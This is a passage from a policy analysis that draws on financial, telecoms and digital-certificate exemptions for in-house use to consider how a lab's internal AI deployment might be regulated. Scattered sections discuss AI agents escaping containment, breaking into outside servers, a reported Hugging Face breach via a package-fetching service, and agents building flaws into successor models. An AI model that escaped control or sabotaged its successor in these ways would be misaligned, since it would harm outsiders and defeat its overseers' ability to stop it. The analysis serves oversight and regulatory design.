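As a result, regulators can now see individual swaps but have no regular view of a family office as a whole. Evan Hall, a lawyer whom Kramon interviewed, could not think of any US rule that deals directly with the systemic risk from family offices. His colleague Vicki Odette defended the families' privacy and thought new SEC rules were unlikely any time soon. The law professor Allison Tait told Kramon that registration would not fix everything but would be an easy start, because it would only require removing an exemption.

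### Swaps within one group

EU law also treats a vehicle more lightly than a fund if it invests a family's private wealth without raising outside money. Its rules on derivatives within a corporate group show how an exemption can come with more supervision.

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012 requires many firms to clear certain standard derivatives through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller and collects margin from both. For uncleared derivatives, EMIR often requires the two sides to exchange margin directly. Both rules protect each side against the other's failure.

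Suppose a bank's Spanish subsidiary sells a swap to a local manufacturer, then passes the risk to the bank's trading desk in Paris through a second swap. The second swap moves risk within the group without adding any, because any loss the subsidiary makes on it is a gain for the Paris desk. Requiring clearing or margin for the second swap would tie up money without making the group as a whole safer.

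EMIR therefore exempts intragroup transactions, but the two companies must generally belong to the same set of fully consolidated accounts and be subject to centralised procedures for evaluating, measuring and controlling risk. To avoid clearing, two companies in the EU must notify their supervisors at least 30 days before they first use the exemption. The supervisors can object during those 30 days if the companies don't meet the conditions, or later if they stop meeting them. Exempting a swap with a group company outside the EU requires a supervisor's authorisation.

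The margin exemption also requires that there be no current or foreseeable legal or practical obstacle to moving money promptly between the two companies. The theory that losses and gains cancel within a group depends on this, because a profit in Paris cannot cover a loss in Madrid if a court or regulator has frozen the money. Financial firms in different EU countries also need approval from both supervisors, and companies that use the exemption must publicly disclose that they do.

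Financial groups must still report their exempt swaps. Since 2019, some groups whose parent is not a financial firm have been able to claim an exemption from reporting as well, but they too must notify their supervisors, who have three months to object.

The exemption also covers only the swap between Madrid and Paris, so the original swap with the manufacturer remains subject to the ordinary rules. This limit, more than any of the paperwork, is why the exemption poses little danger to outsiders.

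### Payment tools of limited use

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, generally requires a licence to provide payment services. Article 3(k) excludes payment tools that have only limited uses, such as a shop's own gift card, a card that works within a small network of retailers, or a fuel card that buys only a very narrow range of goods. Article 3(n) also excludes payments between a parent company and its subsidiaries, or between subsidiaries of the same parent, if no payment provider from outside the group acts as an intermediary.

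A limited network has customers, so it is not strictly internal use, but its history is still useful. The first Payment Services Directive, of 2007, contained a similar exclusion, and some of the networks it exempted became very large. The recitals to PSD2 describe networks that handled significant payment volumes and offered hundreds or thousands of products to consumers, who did not have the law's protection.

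Legislators responded by narrowing the definition and adding a duty to notify. Under Article 37, a provider that relies on the limited-network or narrow-range exclusion must notify its national supervisor once its payments exceed €1 million over the preceding 12 months. The notice must describe the service and identify the exclusion claimed. The supervisor then decides whether the service qualifies, and public registers list the services that do. A provider whose service does not qualify must get a licence or change its business.

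The €1 million threshold is low enough for the supervisor to learn of a network while it is still small. Crossing it doesn't end the exemption, so a provider has less reason to stay just below it than if it were a limit. The intragroup exclusion has no similar notification duty, presumably because a company that pays its own subsidiary puts no consumer's money at risk.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive, which kept both exclusions and the €1 million notice. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the package in November 2025. PSD2 continues to apply until the new rules take effect.

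### The example lab under these rules

Suppose a legislature copied the family office rule for AI and exempted any developer that uses its model only for itself and does not offer it to the public. The example lab would qualify. It might fail a strict version of the ownership condition if it had outside investors, but their presence says little about the danger to strangers. The lab would not have to notify anyone, and the exemption would apply whether it ran ten agents or a million. (If the lab used the model to trade for its own account, financial rules on algorithmic trading might apply.)

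Outsiders would have less protection than Archegos's banks, which chose to deal with Archegos, could question it and had the right to demand more margin. A company whose servers the lab's agents break into has none of these protections. Information would be fragmented, as it was with Archegos. A cloud provider might know how much computing power the lab used, and contractors might see some of the model's answers, but neither would know everything the model could do. Reports from cloud providers might still be valuable because the lab would not control them, just as Archegos did not control the banks' swap reports.

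A rule modelled on EMIR would require the lab to notify a regulator 30 days before the first internal use, show that it had central risk controls and keep reporting afterwards. Instead of meeting EMIR's condition about moving money, the lab might have to show that it could stop its agents promptly. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, which suggests that this condition would be hard to meet.

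EMIR's exemption ends where a trade leaves the group, and the equivalent point for a lab might be where an agent gains access to outside systems. The comparison is weaker here because swaps within a group cancel out, whereas nothing inside a lab cancels the harm that an escaped agent causes. The lab might also not know that an agent had gained access. A regulator would therefore need to check the lab's containment directly rather than rely on the lab's statement that it used the model only internally.

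The PSD2 approach needs a different measure of size, because a lab with no customers would never reach a threshold based on payments. The law could instead count the computing power the lab spends on running its models internally. This could also cover a more efficient successor model that a training threshold would miss. But a notice based on the previous 12 months would arrive too late, because a lab that replaced its internal model every few months could go through several before it had to tell anyone about the first.

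## Finance: trading algorithms and bank models built for a firm's own use

A firm that trades its own money with its own software has no clients to protect, but its software can quickly change prices for everyone else in the market. EU and US regulators have therefore written rules for automated trading that apply even when a firm trades only for itself. US bank supervisors, for a different reason, expect banks to test and keep track of the models they build for internal use.

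### Trading on own account in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, generally requires a firm to obtain authorisation before it trades or provides investment services as a business. Several exemptions cover in-house activity, as the text in ESMA's *Article 2 Exemptions* shows. A company doesn't need authorisation to provide investment services only to its parent, its subsidiaries or its parent's other subsidiaries. Article 2(1)(d) also exempts a person who only deals on own account, which means trading with their own money. (Commodity derivatives and emission allowances have separate exemptions.)

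A firm can lose the own-account exemption in four ways. The first two are acting as a market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell, and filling clients' orders from its own account. The third is joining an exchange as a member, unless the firm is a non-financial company managing its cash or hedging its business risks. The fourth is using a high-frequency algorithmic trading technique. A high-frequency firm may have no clients, so the law covers it only because of how its software trades.

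A trading technique counts as high-frequency if it combines infrastructure built to minimise delay, a system that creates and sends orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages during the day. The European Commission later set that rate at an average of two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across a trading venue. According to Hogan Lovells' *MiFID II algorithmic trading*, firms that traded this way on their own account could use the exemption under the first MiFID. They now need authorisation unless another exemption applies.

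Some traders are exempt from authorisation but must still control their algorithms. Article 1(5) applies most of the directive's algorithm rules to certain exempt members of trading venues, including insurers and pension funds. ESMA treats these members like investment firms in its 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading. A legislature could do the same for AI, exempting in-house use from licensing but still requiring tests and a way to shut the system down.

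A company that trades its own money more slowly, through a broker, can remain exempt even if an algorithm makes the decisions. But if the broker gives the company direct electronic access to a trading venue, the broker must monitor the company's orders and set limits on them.

### The duties in Article 17

Article 17 of MiFID II applies to algorithmic trading at any speed. A firm that trades this way must notify its home supervisor and the supervisor of any venue where it does so as a member. It doesn't need approval for each algorithm, but a supervisor can demand a description of its strategies, limits, controls and tests.

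According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* (2025), the firm's systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, keep within trading limits and stop incorrect orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements. Before using a new algorithm or substantially changing an old one, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must approve it. Automatic checks must block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

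High-frequency firms must store time-sequenced records of their trading, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series*. These records let a supervisor reconstruct what an algorithm did, including the orders it cancelled, even if nobody outside the firm has complained.

These duties apply to in-house tools because other traders share the market. According to ESMA's briefing, erroneous orders threaten the firm that sends them and the orderliness and stability of financial markets. EU supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls and found that most firms had them, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

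In the briefing, ESMA also expects firms to manage the risk that a series of small changes could add up to an untested material change in an AI model's output, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains solely responsible for complying with the rules, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, and must itself be able to suspend the algorithm.

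### The Market Access Rule

The SEC took a different approach in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or other trading venue, and covers orders they send with their own capital as well as orders for clients. The SEC called these firms gatekeepers. Traders who aren't brokers can reach the exchange only through one of them, so their orders have to pass the broker's checks.

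The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the rule requires. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, including a limit for the broker itself. It must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

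### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, for itself and its customers. An internal router called SMARS split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

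In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. No procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

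At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, orders carrying the reused flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

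In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

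Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

Customers' orders set off the failure, so this wasn't a purely in-house case. But no customer operated the router, and the unwanted positions belonged to Knight. The SEC could penalise Knight for inadequate controls without showing that it had cheated a client.

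The case also weakens the argument that a firm will look after its own tools because it bears the loss. Knight lost about 38 times the amount of the penalty, and it knew the router better than any regulator could. Yet it hadn't required a second technician to check the installation, a step the SEC thought could have prevented the episode.

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before its router malfunctioned. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The account where unmatched trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. A rule that covers internal tools can fail if nobody outside the firm examines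 the controls before an accident.

### Models inside banks

US bank supervisors can examine such controls in advance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance (SR 11-7) on models. A bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan, value its investments or estimate how much it could lose in a crisis. Customers may never see the model, but a serious error in it could ruin the bank.

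The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition included methods with partly or wholly qualitative inputs, as long as the output was quantitative. A large language model that writes code or sends instructions to other software would fit this definition awkwardly, although the guidance also called for rigorous control of qualitative approaches that fell outside the definition.

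Banks were expected to validate every model, whether they had bought it or built it themselves. Validation means checking a model's design, comparing its predictions with what happened and monitoring it in use. People who had neither built nor used the model, and had no stake in the result, were generally supposed to do this work, partly because a model's users are less likely to question results that favour them. They also needed enough authority to get a model changed. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was not supposed to use the model until it had fixed them, except under very tight constraints.

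The guidance also called for a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Any variation of a model that needed separate validation also needed its own entry. The board was ultimately responsible for keeping model risk within the bank's tolerance, though it could delegate most of the work to senior managers, who had to report to it regularly. Internal auditors checked whether the whole arrangement worked.

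The guidance treated in-house models like any others because its aim was to keep the bank safe. If a bank fails, the government's insurance fund repays deposits up to a limit, so insured depositors have little reason to check how the bank calculates its risks, and supervisors do it instead. The guidance was therefore mainly about harm to the bank: financial loss, bad decisions and damage to its reputation.

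### The 2026 revision and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, inventories and independent challenge but treats them as good practice that banks can adapt. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and some rule-based software. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

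The revision excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce text, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks must still manage these systems under general risk-management expectations. In the accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use them. Specific guidance on bank models therefore still covers an old credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that could move money. This gap exists because the guidance defines its scope by technology, not because the systems are used in-house.

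Without waiting for new guidance, examiners were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations by the summer, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were also asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

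The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title refers to the technologies that US law has until now called artificial intelligence, and the new name follows an executive order. The framework ties the strength of controls to what could happen if an agent failed or someone misused it. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments might need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework covers internal uses such as operations and risk management.

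The OCC's framework for banks' use of "super intelligence" creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It says banks "may" document what an agent is allowed to do, keep an inventory and arrange for human review. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

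### How far the reasons reach the example lab

If the example lab used its model for high-frequency trading with its own money on an EU exchange, it would need authorisation, a kill function and detailed records, even if it had no clients. None of these financial rules would apply to using the same model to design its successor.

The argument for the trading rules is that a private tool can act directly on a system that strangers share. The lab's agents can do this whenever they can reach the internet, so the argument applies well to that part of their work. A law could copy the Market Access Rule by attaching duties to the connection. An automatic check would compare each agent's action with preset limits before it left the lab's network, and staff would need to be able to cut every connection at once. These duties would apply whether the lab was testing the model, doing research with it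 or using it for ordinary work, so they would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

The checks would be harder to design for agents than for trading. A share order has a price and a quantity, so software can easily reject one that is too large. An agent's network requests have no such standard form, and a harmful request may look like a routine download. Orders also reach an exchange through known connections, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for fetching software packages. A kill function can cancel waiting orders, but it couldn't have undone Knight's completed trades, and stopping an agent doesn't recover code it has already copied.

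Controls on connections would do little about harm that develops inside the lab, such as a flawed model training its successor. The 2011 bank guidance is more useful for this. A similar inventory at a lab would have to list the checkpoints that staff were using and the "helpful-only" versions, as well as any models the lab meant to release. Independent staff would validate a model before colleagues relied on it, and temporary exceptions under tight controls could let urgent research continue. The guidance's warning about users also seems relevant, since researchers who depend on their agents may not be the best judges of whether those agents are safe.

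But the lab has no insured deposits, so if it fails, its investors lose their money and no public fund has to repay its customers. Copying the bank guidance literally would also direct attention mainly to whether a model might harm the lab, and a model could be very profitable for the lab while endangering everyone else. Shavell's point about ability to pay offers a better justification. A drafter who relied on it would have to define the risk as harm to third parties.

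The bank guidance also depends on having a permanent supervisor. The largest US banks have dedicated teams of examiners, some of whom work in the banks' offices. These examiners can read the inventory and question the people who validated a model, so they could start asking about AI agents in routine examinations without waiting for a release or a new statute. The lab has no such supervisor. It could keep an excellent inventory that no regulator had the right to read, and METR has seen only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Entity-based regulation of labs could provide a permanent supervisor, though supervision doesn't always prevent large losses, as Credit Suisse's losses on Archegos showed.

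## Telecommunications: private networks

Many companies run communications networks that only their own staff use, such as an office phone system or the radios in a fleet of taxis. Lawmakers in the EU and the US mostly don't regulate the office phone system, because it has no subscribers for the company to overcharge or cut off, but they do regulate the taxi radios, because their signals can interfere with an ambulance's.

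### Public and private networks in the EU

The *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) is the EU directive that sets common telecoms rules for member states. It defines an electronic communications network as almost any system that carries signals by wire, radio or light, including an ordinary office network. A network is public only if its operator uses it "wholly or mainly" to provide publicly available services. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, has advised that a service is publicly available when, in principle, any customer can subscribe to it. BEREC lists internal corporate networks and a café's Wi-Fi among the services that may not meet this description.

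The Code's consumer rights depend on this distinction. Someone who buys a phone contract must get a clear summary of its terms, generally can't be tied in for more than 24 months, and can keep their number when they switch provider. An employee with a desk phone has none of these rights against their employer. Emergency calls are an exception, because people at work may need an ambulance too. Member states must promote access to the emergency number 112 from private networks that can make calls to public ones.

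Authorisation is less clear-cut. A telecoms company can start business in the EU under a general authorisation, a set of conditions that each country publishes in advance, without an individual licence. The country may also require it to notify the regulator. The Code defines "provision" of a network to include simply setting one up or operating it. So "provide" doesn't need a second party here, unlike the verbs discussed in Section 1, and a private network can come under the general authorisation. Some of the most important rights and duties still don't apply to it. For example, only operators of public networks have the right and the duty to negotiate connections with one another.

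The rules on security have changed the most. The Code originally required only providers of public networks and publicly available services to manage security risks and report serious incidents. In October 2024 the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, replaced those articles. NIS2 covers public telecoms providers of any size and most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health. These organisations must protect the systems they use for their own operations. A large hospital's internal network now comes under a security law because patients depend on the hospital, even though the network is still private.

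### The proposed Digital Networks Act

The European Commission proposed on 21 January 2026 to replace the Code with a Digital Networks Act. The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the change is meant to make the rules apply uniformly. The proposal would keep the core scope of the present rules, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

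Draft Article 10(1), quoted in Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* (2026), would require anyone who intends to provide electronic communications networks or services to notify a national regulator. That wording isn't limited to public networks, but the final definitions and exceptions would determine whether a company has to notify a regulator about a network it runs only for itself.

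Those are some way off. In June the member states' working party had gone through the articles on scope and definitions but had not finished its first reading of the text. *Digital Networks Act* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that at a ministers' meeting that month, several governments criticised the proposal as too centralised and asked for more time to negotiate. At the end of October the European Parliament's lead committee had a draft report but had not yet reached the amendment stage. The Code applies in the meantime.

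The draft report would also create a new category, the "significant traffic provider", for any company that originates or delivers at least 2% of the internet traffic that reaches EU users at peak hours. Such a company might sell no telecoms service, but its size would matter because of the load it puts on other companies' networks. Loi (2026) objects in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, an article on a technology-industry blog, that the 2% figure is arbitrary and that nobody has explained how to measure it across a decentralised internet. A threshold based on effects has to answer the second objection in particular, since effects are much harder for a regulator to measure than customer numbers.

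### Common carriers in the United States

In the United States, whether an operator is a common carrier has traditionally depended on how it deals with potential customers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulate the rates and service of common carriers, but its definition is circular: a common carrier is someone engaged as a common carrier for hire. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had to interpret this definition in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (*NARUC v. FCC*, 1976).

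The FCC had set aside some mobile radio frequencies for cellular telephones, which were still at least two years from operation. It had set aside others for private systems, mainly the dispatch radios that police forces, fire departments and taxi companies ran for their own use. The FCC also wanted to let a new kind of business use the private frequencies to sell radio service to others without being subject to the rules on rates and service. The association of state utility regulators challenged this.

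The court went back to the older law on transporting goods and passengers. Judges had held common carriers to a stricter duty of care because they solicited business from the public, and because shippers and travellers had no control over their safety. The court concluded that a common carrier is one who "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently", and that charging for the service was not enough to make a business one. A common carrier could offer something so specialised that few people wanted it, and could turn customers away when it was full. But a business that decided case by case whom to serve, and on what terms, was a private carrier. The court saw no sign that the new radio businesses would have to serve all comers or would choose to, and it upheld the FCC's plan.

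This test excludes much more than in-house use, because a private carrier can have many customers as long as it chooses them. For mobile services, Congress replaced the test in 1993 with a law that classified every service as either commercial or private, as Johnston describes in *Regulatory Treatment of Mobile Services*.

### Wiretaps and networks that connect to the internet

Police with a court order could once tap a telephone by attaching equipment to a copper wire, but digital networks made this harder. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) therefore requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that authorised officials can intercept messages on them. The Act is meant to help law enforcement rather than to protect customers or competitors.

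47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(2)(B) exempts equipment, facilities and services that support the transport or switching of communications for private networks from this requirement. The exemption doesn't limit the government's power to wiretap, which comes from other statutes that CALEA left unchanged. Investigators with a valid order can still try to intercept messages on a company's internal network, but the company doesn't have to prepare the network for interception in advance.

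Few private networks stayed separate from public ones once offices and universities joined the internet. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to confirm that CALEA covered broadband and internet telephone services. CALEA lets the FCC treat a provider as a carrier if its service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and covering it is in the public interest. The FCC used this power in 2005 to extend CALEA to providers of both services.

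The FCC dealt with private networks in a footnote. If a network let its members communicate with each other, or use shared libraries closed to the public, it appeared to be private and its provider was not a carrier. If the network connected to the internet or the public telephone system, CALEA covered the providers of the facilities that "support the connection", but the inside of the network remained exempt.

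Universities feared that the word "support" could be read to cover a whole campus network, since in some sense every router supports the connection. The American Council on Education, which represents them, sued. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to decide how far the word reached. The judges noted that the order expressly excluded private networks and said that if the FCC ever applied the order more broadly, someone could sue then.

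The main dispute was about broadband providers. CALEA exempts "information services", and the FCC had classed broadband as an information service under a different statute, the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The council argued that the two nearly identical definitions had to have the same result. The court disagreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that the 1996 Act was about what companies offer to consumers, who saw broadband as a single information service. CALEA was about law enforcement, so the FCC could separate out the part of the service that carried messages and regulate only that. Judge Edwards, in dissent, thought this made the exemption meaningless and called the FCC's reasoning "gobbledygook". He wrote that the FCC should ask Congress if it wanted more authority.

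The dissent might have a stronger case today. The majority deferred to the FCC's reading because it was reasonable, even if another reading might have been better. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, although judges must still respect a power that Congress has clearly delegated, as it arguably did here. An agency reading "deploy" in an AI statute to include internal use would be in a weaker position than the FCC was, unless the statute expressly empowered it to extend the law.

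The universities were fairly content with the outcome. According to the request for a rehearing, published by the digital rights group EFF, some of the challengers didn't join it because the ruling had given them the main thing they wanted. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reported that the council was encouraged because private networks, including those of many research institutions and corporations, stayed outside the law. Computerwoche's *US gov't wiretapping laws and your network* told network managers that a network with "absolutely no possible method" of passing traffic to the internet was clearly exempt, but that the status of connected networks was unclear.

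### Why private radio still needs permission

A company's radio signals travel beyond its property. If two firms in the same town transmit on the same frequency, both may be unable to hear their own drivers, whether or not either firm sells radio service to customers. US law therefore requires a licence to transmit, unless the FCC has made an exception.

According to *NARUC v. FCC*, a taxi company that used radio only for itself was exempt from control of its rates and service. The FCC could also grant its application without a 30-day wait, and its rivals had no guaranteed right to petition against it. The company still had to apply for a licence. European countries can similarly require a factory to get a licence for the frequencies its private 5G network uses, even if only the factory's own machines use the network.

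Some radio equipment is too weak to justify a licence for each user. The FCC lets anyone operate a Wi-Fi router or a wireless doorbell without a licence, but the device must stay within technical limits and generally needs FCC equipment authorisation before it is sold. Authorisation involves laboratory measurements, which would be out of proportion for a hobbyist building a device at home.

An FCC rule, published in the online edition of the federal regulations as eCFR's *Home-built devices*, exempts a device from authorisation if the builder doesn't market it, doesn't make it from a kit, and builds no more than five for personal use. The FCC recognises that the builder may be unable to measure the signal, and instead expects "good engineering practices" and an effort to meet the technical standards as far as practicable. A company that built radios for its delivery drivers would struggle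 to show that they were for personal use.

Home-built devices are also subject to section 15.5 of the same regulations, which prohibits harmful interference. If the FCC notifies an operator that a device is causing such interference, the operator must switch it off until they have fixed the problem, even if the device is home-made and nobody else has ever used it.

The exemption works because five weak transmitters can't do much damage, interference is usually noticeable, engineers can trace a signal to its source while it lasts, and the harm mostly ends when the device is turned off.

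### The example lab's network

Rules modelled on telecoms customers' rights would not cover the example lab, which has no customers. The common-carrier test would also exclude some labs with customers. A lab could supply a dangerous model to twenty hand-picked companies, negotiate separately with each one, and remain private in the sense of *NARUC v. FCC*. NIS2's approach would be more useful. A legislature could name frontier labs as organisations whose security matters to outsiders, and their duties would then extend to internal systems regardless of who used them.

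Under a rule modelled on the FCC's 2005 order, the lab's agents would be exempt if they worked on a sealed cluster of computers. If they could download software or read web pages, whoever ran the internet connection would have duties, such as recording the agents' traffic and blocking some of it. A drafter could therefore use internet access as the boundary for the automatic checks that the Market Access Rule suggests.

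Establishing that a network is sealed would be harder, as the Hugging Face breach showed. An exemption for sealed networks should therefore depend on whether traffic can get out, not on whether the lab meant to prevent it. An independent tester would probably need to try to get traffic out before the agents start work, and again whenever the lab changes the network.

The universities' worry about the word "support" would also arise here. If the duty covered only the link, the lab could keep its research confidential, but a monitor there would see an agent's requests without the reasoning that led to them. Extending the duty to the agents' internal logs would catch more, but it would also expose the lab's most valuable secrets to officials, and labs would have good grounds to resist it. A court may leave this question for later, as the D.C. Circuit did, but whoever drafts the duty should settle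 it.

Radio licensing is the closest match to the risk from internally deployed AI, because it protects people other than the licensee and applies before the first transmission. Copying it for AI would be difficult. The FCC can limit a transmitter's frequency and power, which engineers can measure, but there is no comparable unit for the harm an AI agent might do.

The home-built rule might suit researchers who deliberately train small models to have bad traits so they can study those traits. They could skip formal approval if they kept the models to themselves and followed good practice, and they would have to stop if anything affected outsiders. The rule couldn't limit the number of models, though, because a lab can run thousands of copies of one. An order to stop would also come too late if a large model's agents could do lasting damage within hours, or if their victims couldn't tell where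 an attack came from.

A transmitter in a shielded room has no effect on anyone outside it. A sealed network gives less protection, because the lab's staff will eventually take the results out. The lab could keep its agents off the internet for a year and then release the successor they designed, along with any flaws they built into it. A duty that applied only to agents connected to the internet would not have covered any of that work.

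## Digital identity: closed systems for certificates and signatures

EU law on digital identity exempts services that a closed group uses only among its own members. Browser makers make a similar distinction in their own rules for the certificates that identify websites. Three incidents between 2012 and 2015 tested that distinction. In each, the holder of a certificate meant to use it only on its own network, but browsers outside that network would also have trusted it.

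### Certificates, signatures and the authorities that issue them

A customer who visits a bank's website needs to know that the bank's own server is answering. The server can help prove this with two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which a browser can use to check that the server holds the private one. This doesn't show that the server belongs to the bank, so the server also presents a certificate, a short electronic document that links a public key to a named website, person or company. An organisation called a certificate authority checks the link and signs the certificate with its own private key.

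Each browser relies on a list of certificate authorities. Each authority on the list has a root certificate, which it mostly uses to sign intermediate certificates. These are then used to sign the certificates of websites. The browser follows the signatures from a website's certificate back to the root. Unless an intermediate certificate contains technical limits, whoever holds its private key can make a certificate for any website, including a bank's, and browsers will normally accept it without a warning.

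Electronic signatures on documents can use the same method. A person signs a contract with a private key, and a certificate shows whose key it is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, calls all of these, and related services such as electronic time stamps, "trust services". Providers are liable for damage they cause deliberately or through negligence. They need a supervisor's approval and regular audits if they want "qualified" status, which lets them support signatures with the same legal effect as handwritten ones.

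### The closed-system exclusion

Article 2(2) of eIDAS excludes trust services "used exclusively within closed systems" that result from national law or from agreements between a defined set of participants. The exclusion would cover certificates that a company gives its employees for signing holiday requests. It might also cover signatures on records that several hospitals agree to exchange only among themselves, because the participants don't have to belong to one organisation.

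Recital 21 explains the exclusion, giving the example of a system that a business or public administration sets up to manage internal procedures. It describes the excluded systems as having no effect on third parties, and it reserves the regulation's requirements for services that are open to the public and affect third parties. A supplier who receives a signed contract has to rely on a certificate authority that it didn't choose and can't inspect, but employees who sign holiday requests depend only on their employer, which already decides those requests.

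The 2024 reform left both passages in place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) introduced digital identity wallets and added electronic archives and ledgers to the list of trust services. It rewrote the paragraphs around Article 2(2) but did not change that paragraph. Its recitals did not replace the old ones, so Recital 21 still explains the exclusion. The European Union's *Recital 11* of the NIS2 cybersecurity directive repeats the exclusion for that directive. A hospital's internal signature service is therefore exempt from the duties of a trust service provider, though NIS2 may still cover the hospital itself.

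Article 2(2) sets no size limit and doesn't require the operator of a closed system to notify anyone. In this respect it is closer to the family office rule than to the EU's rules on intragroup swaps.

### Public and private certificate authorities

A company can also act as its own certificate authority. It creates a root certificate and installs it on the computers it manages, which then accept any certificate that leads back to that root. Other people's browsers will show a warning, so a mistake by the company can cause only its own computers to accept a false certificate.

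Browser makers therefore don't apply their rules to private authorities. Certificate authorities and browser makers together write the common rules for public ones, the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). These rules don't cover a company that runs its own certificates for internal purposes only, provided no software supplier distributes its root certificate. The second condition matters most because it depends on who will trust the certificates, not on what the company intends. Google's Chrome Root Program, which decides which authorities Chrome trusts, has likewise told companies that its policy doesn't apply to authorities that serve only their own organisation. When Chrome stops trusting a public authority, a company can even keep trusting it on its own computers, according to the Chrome Root Program's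 *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

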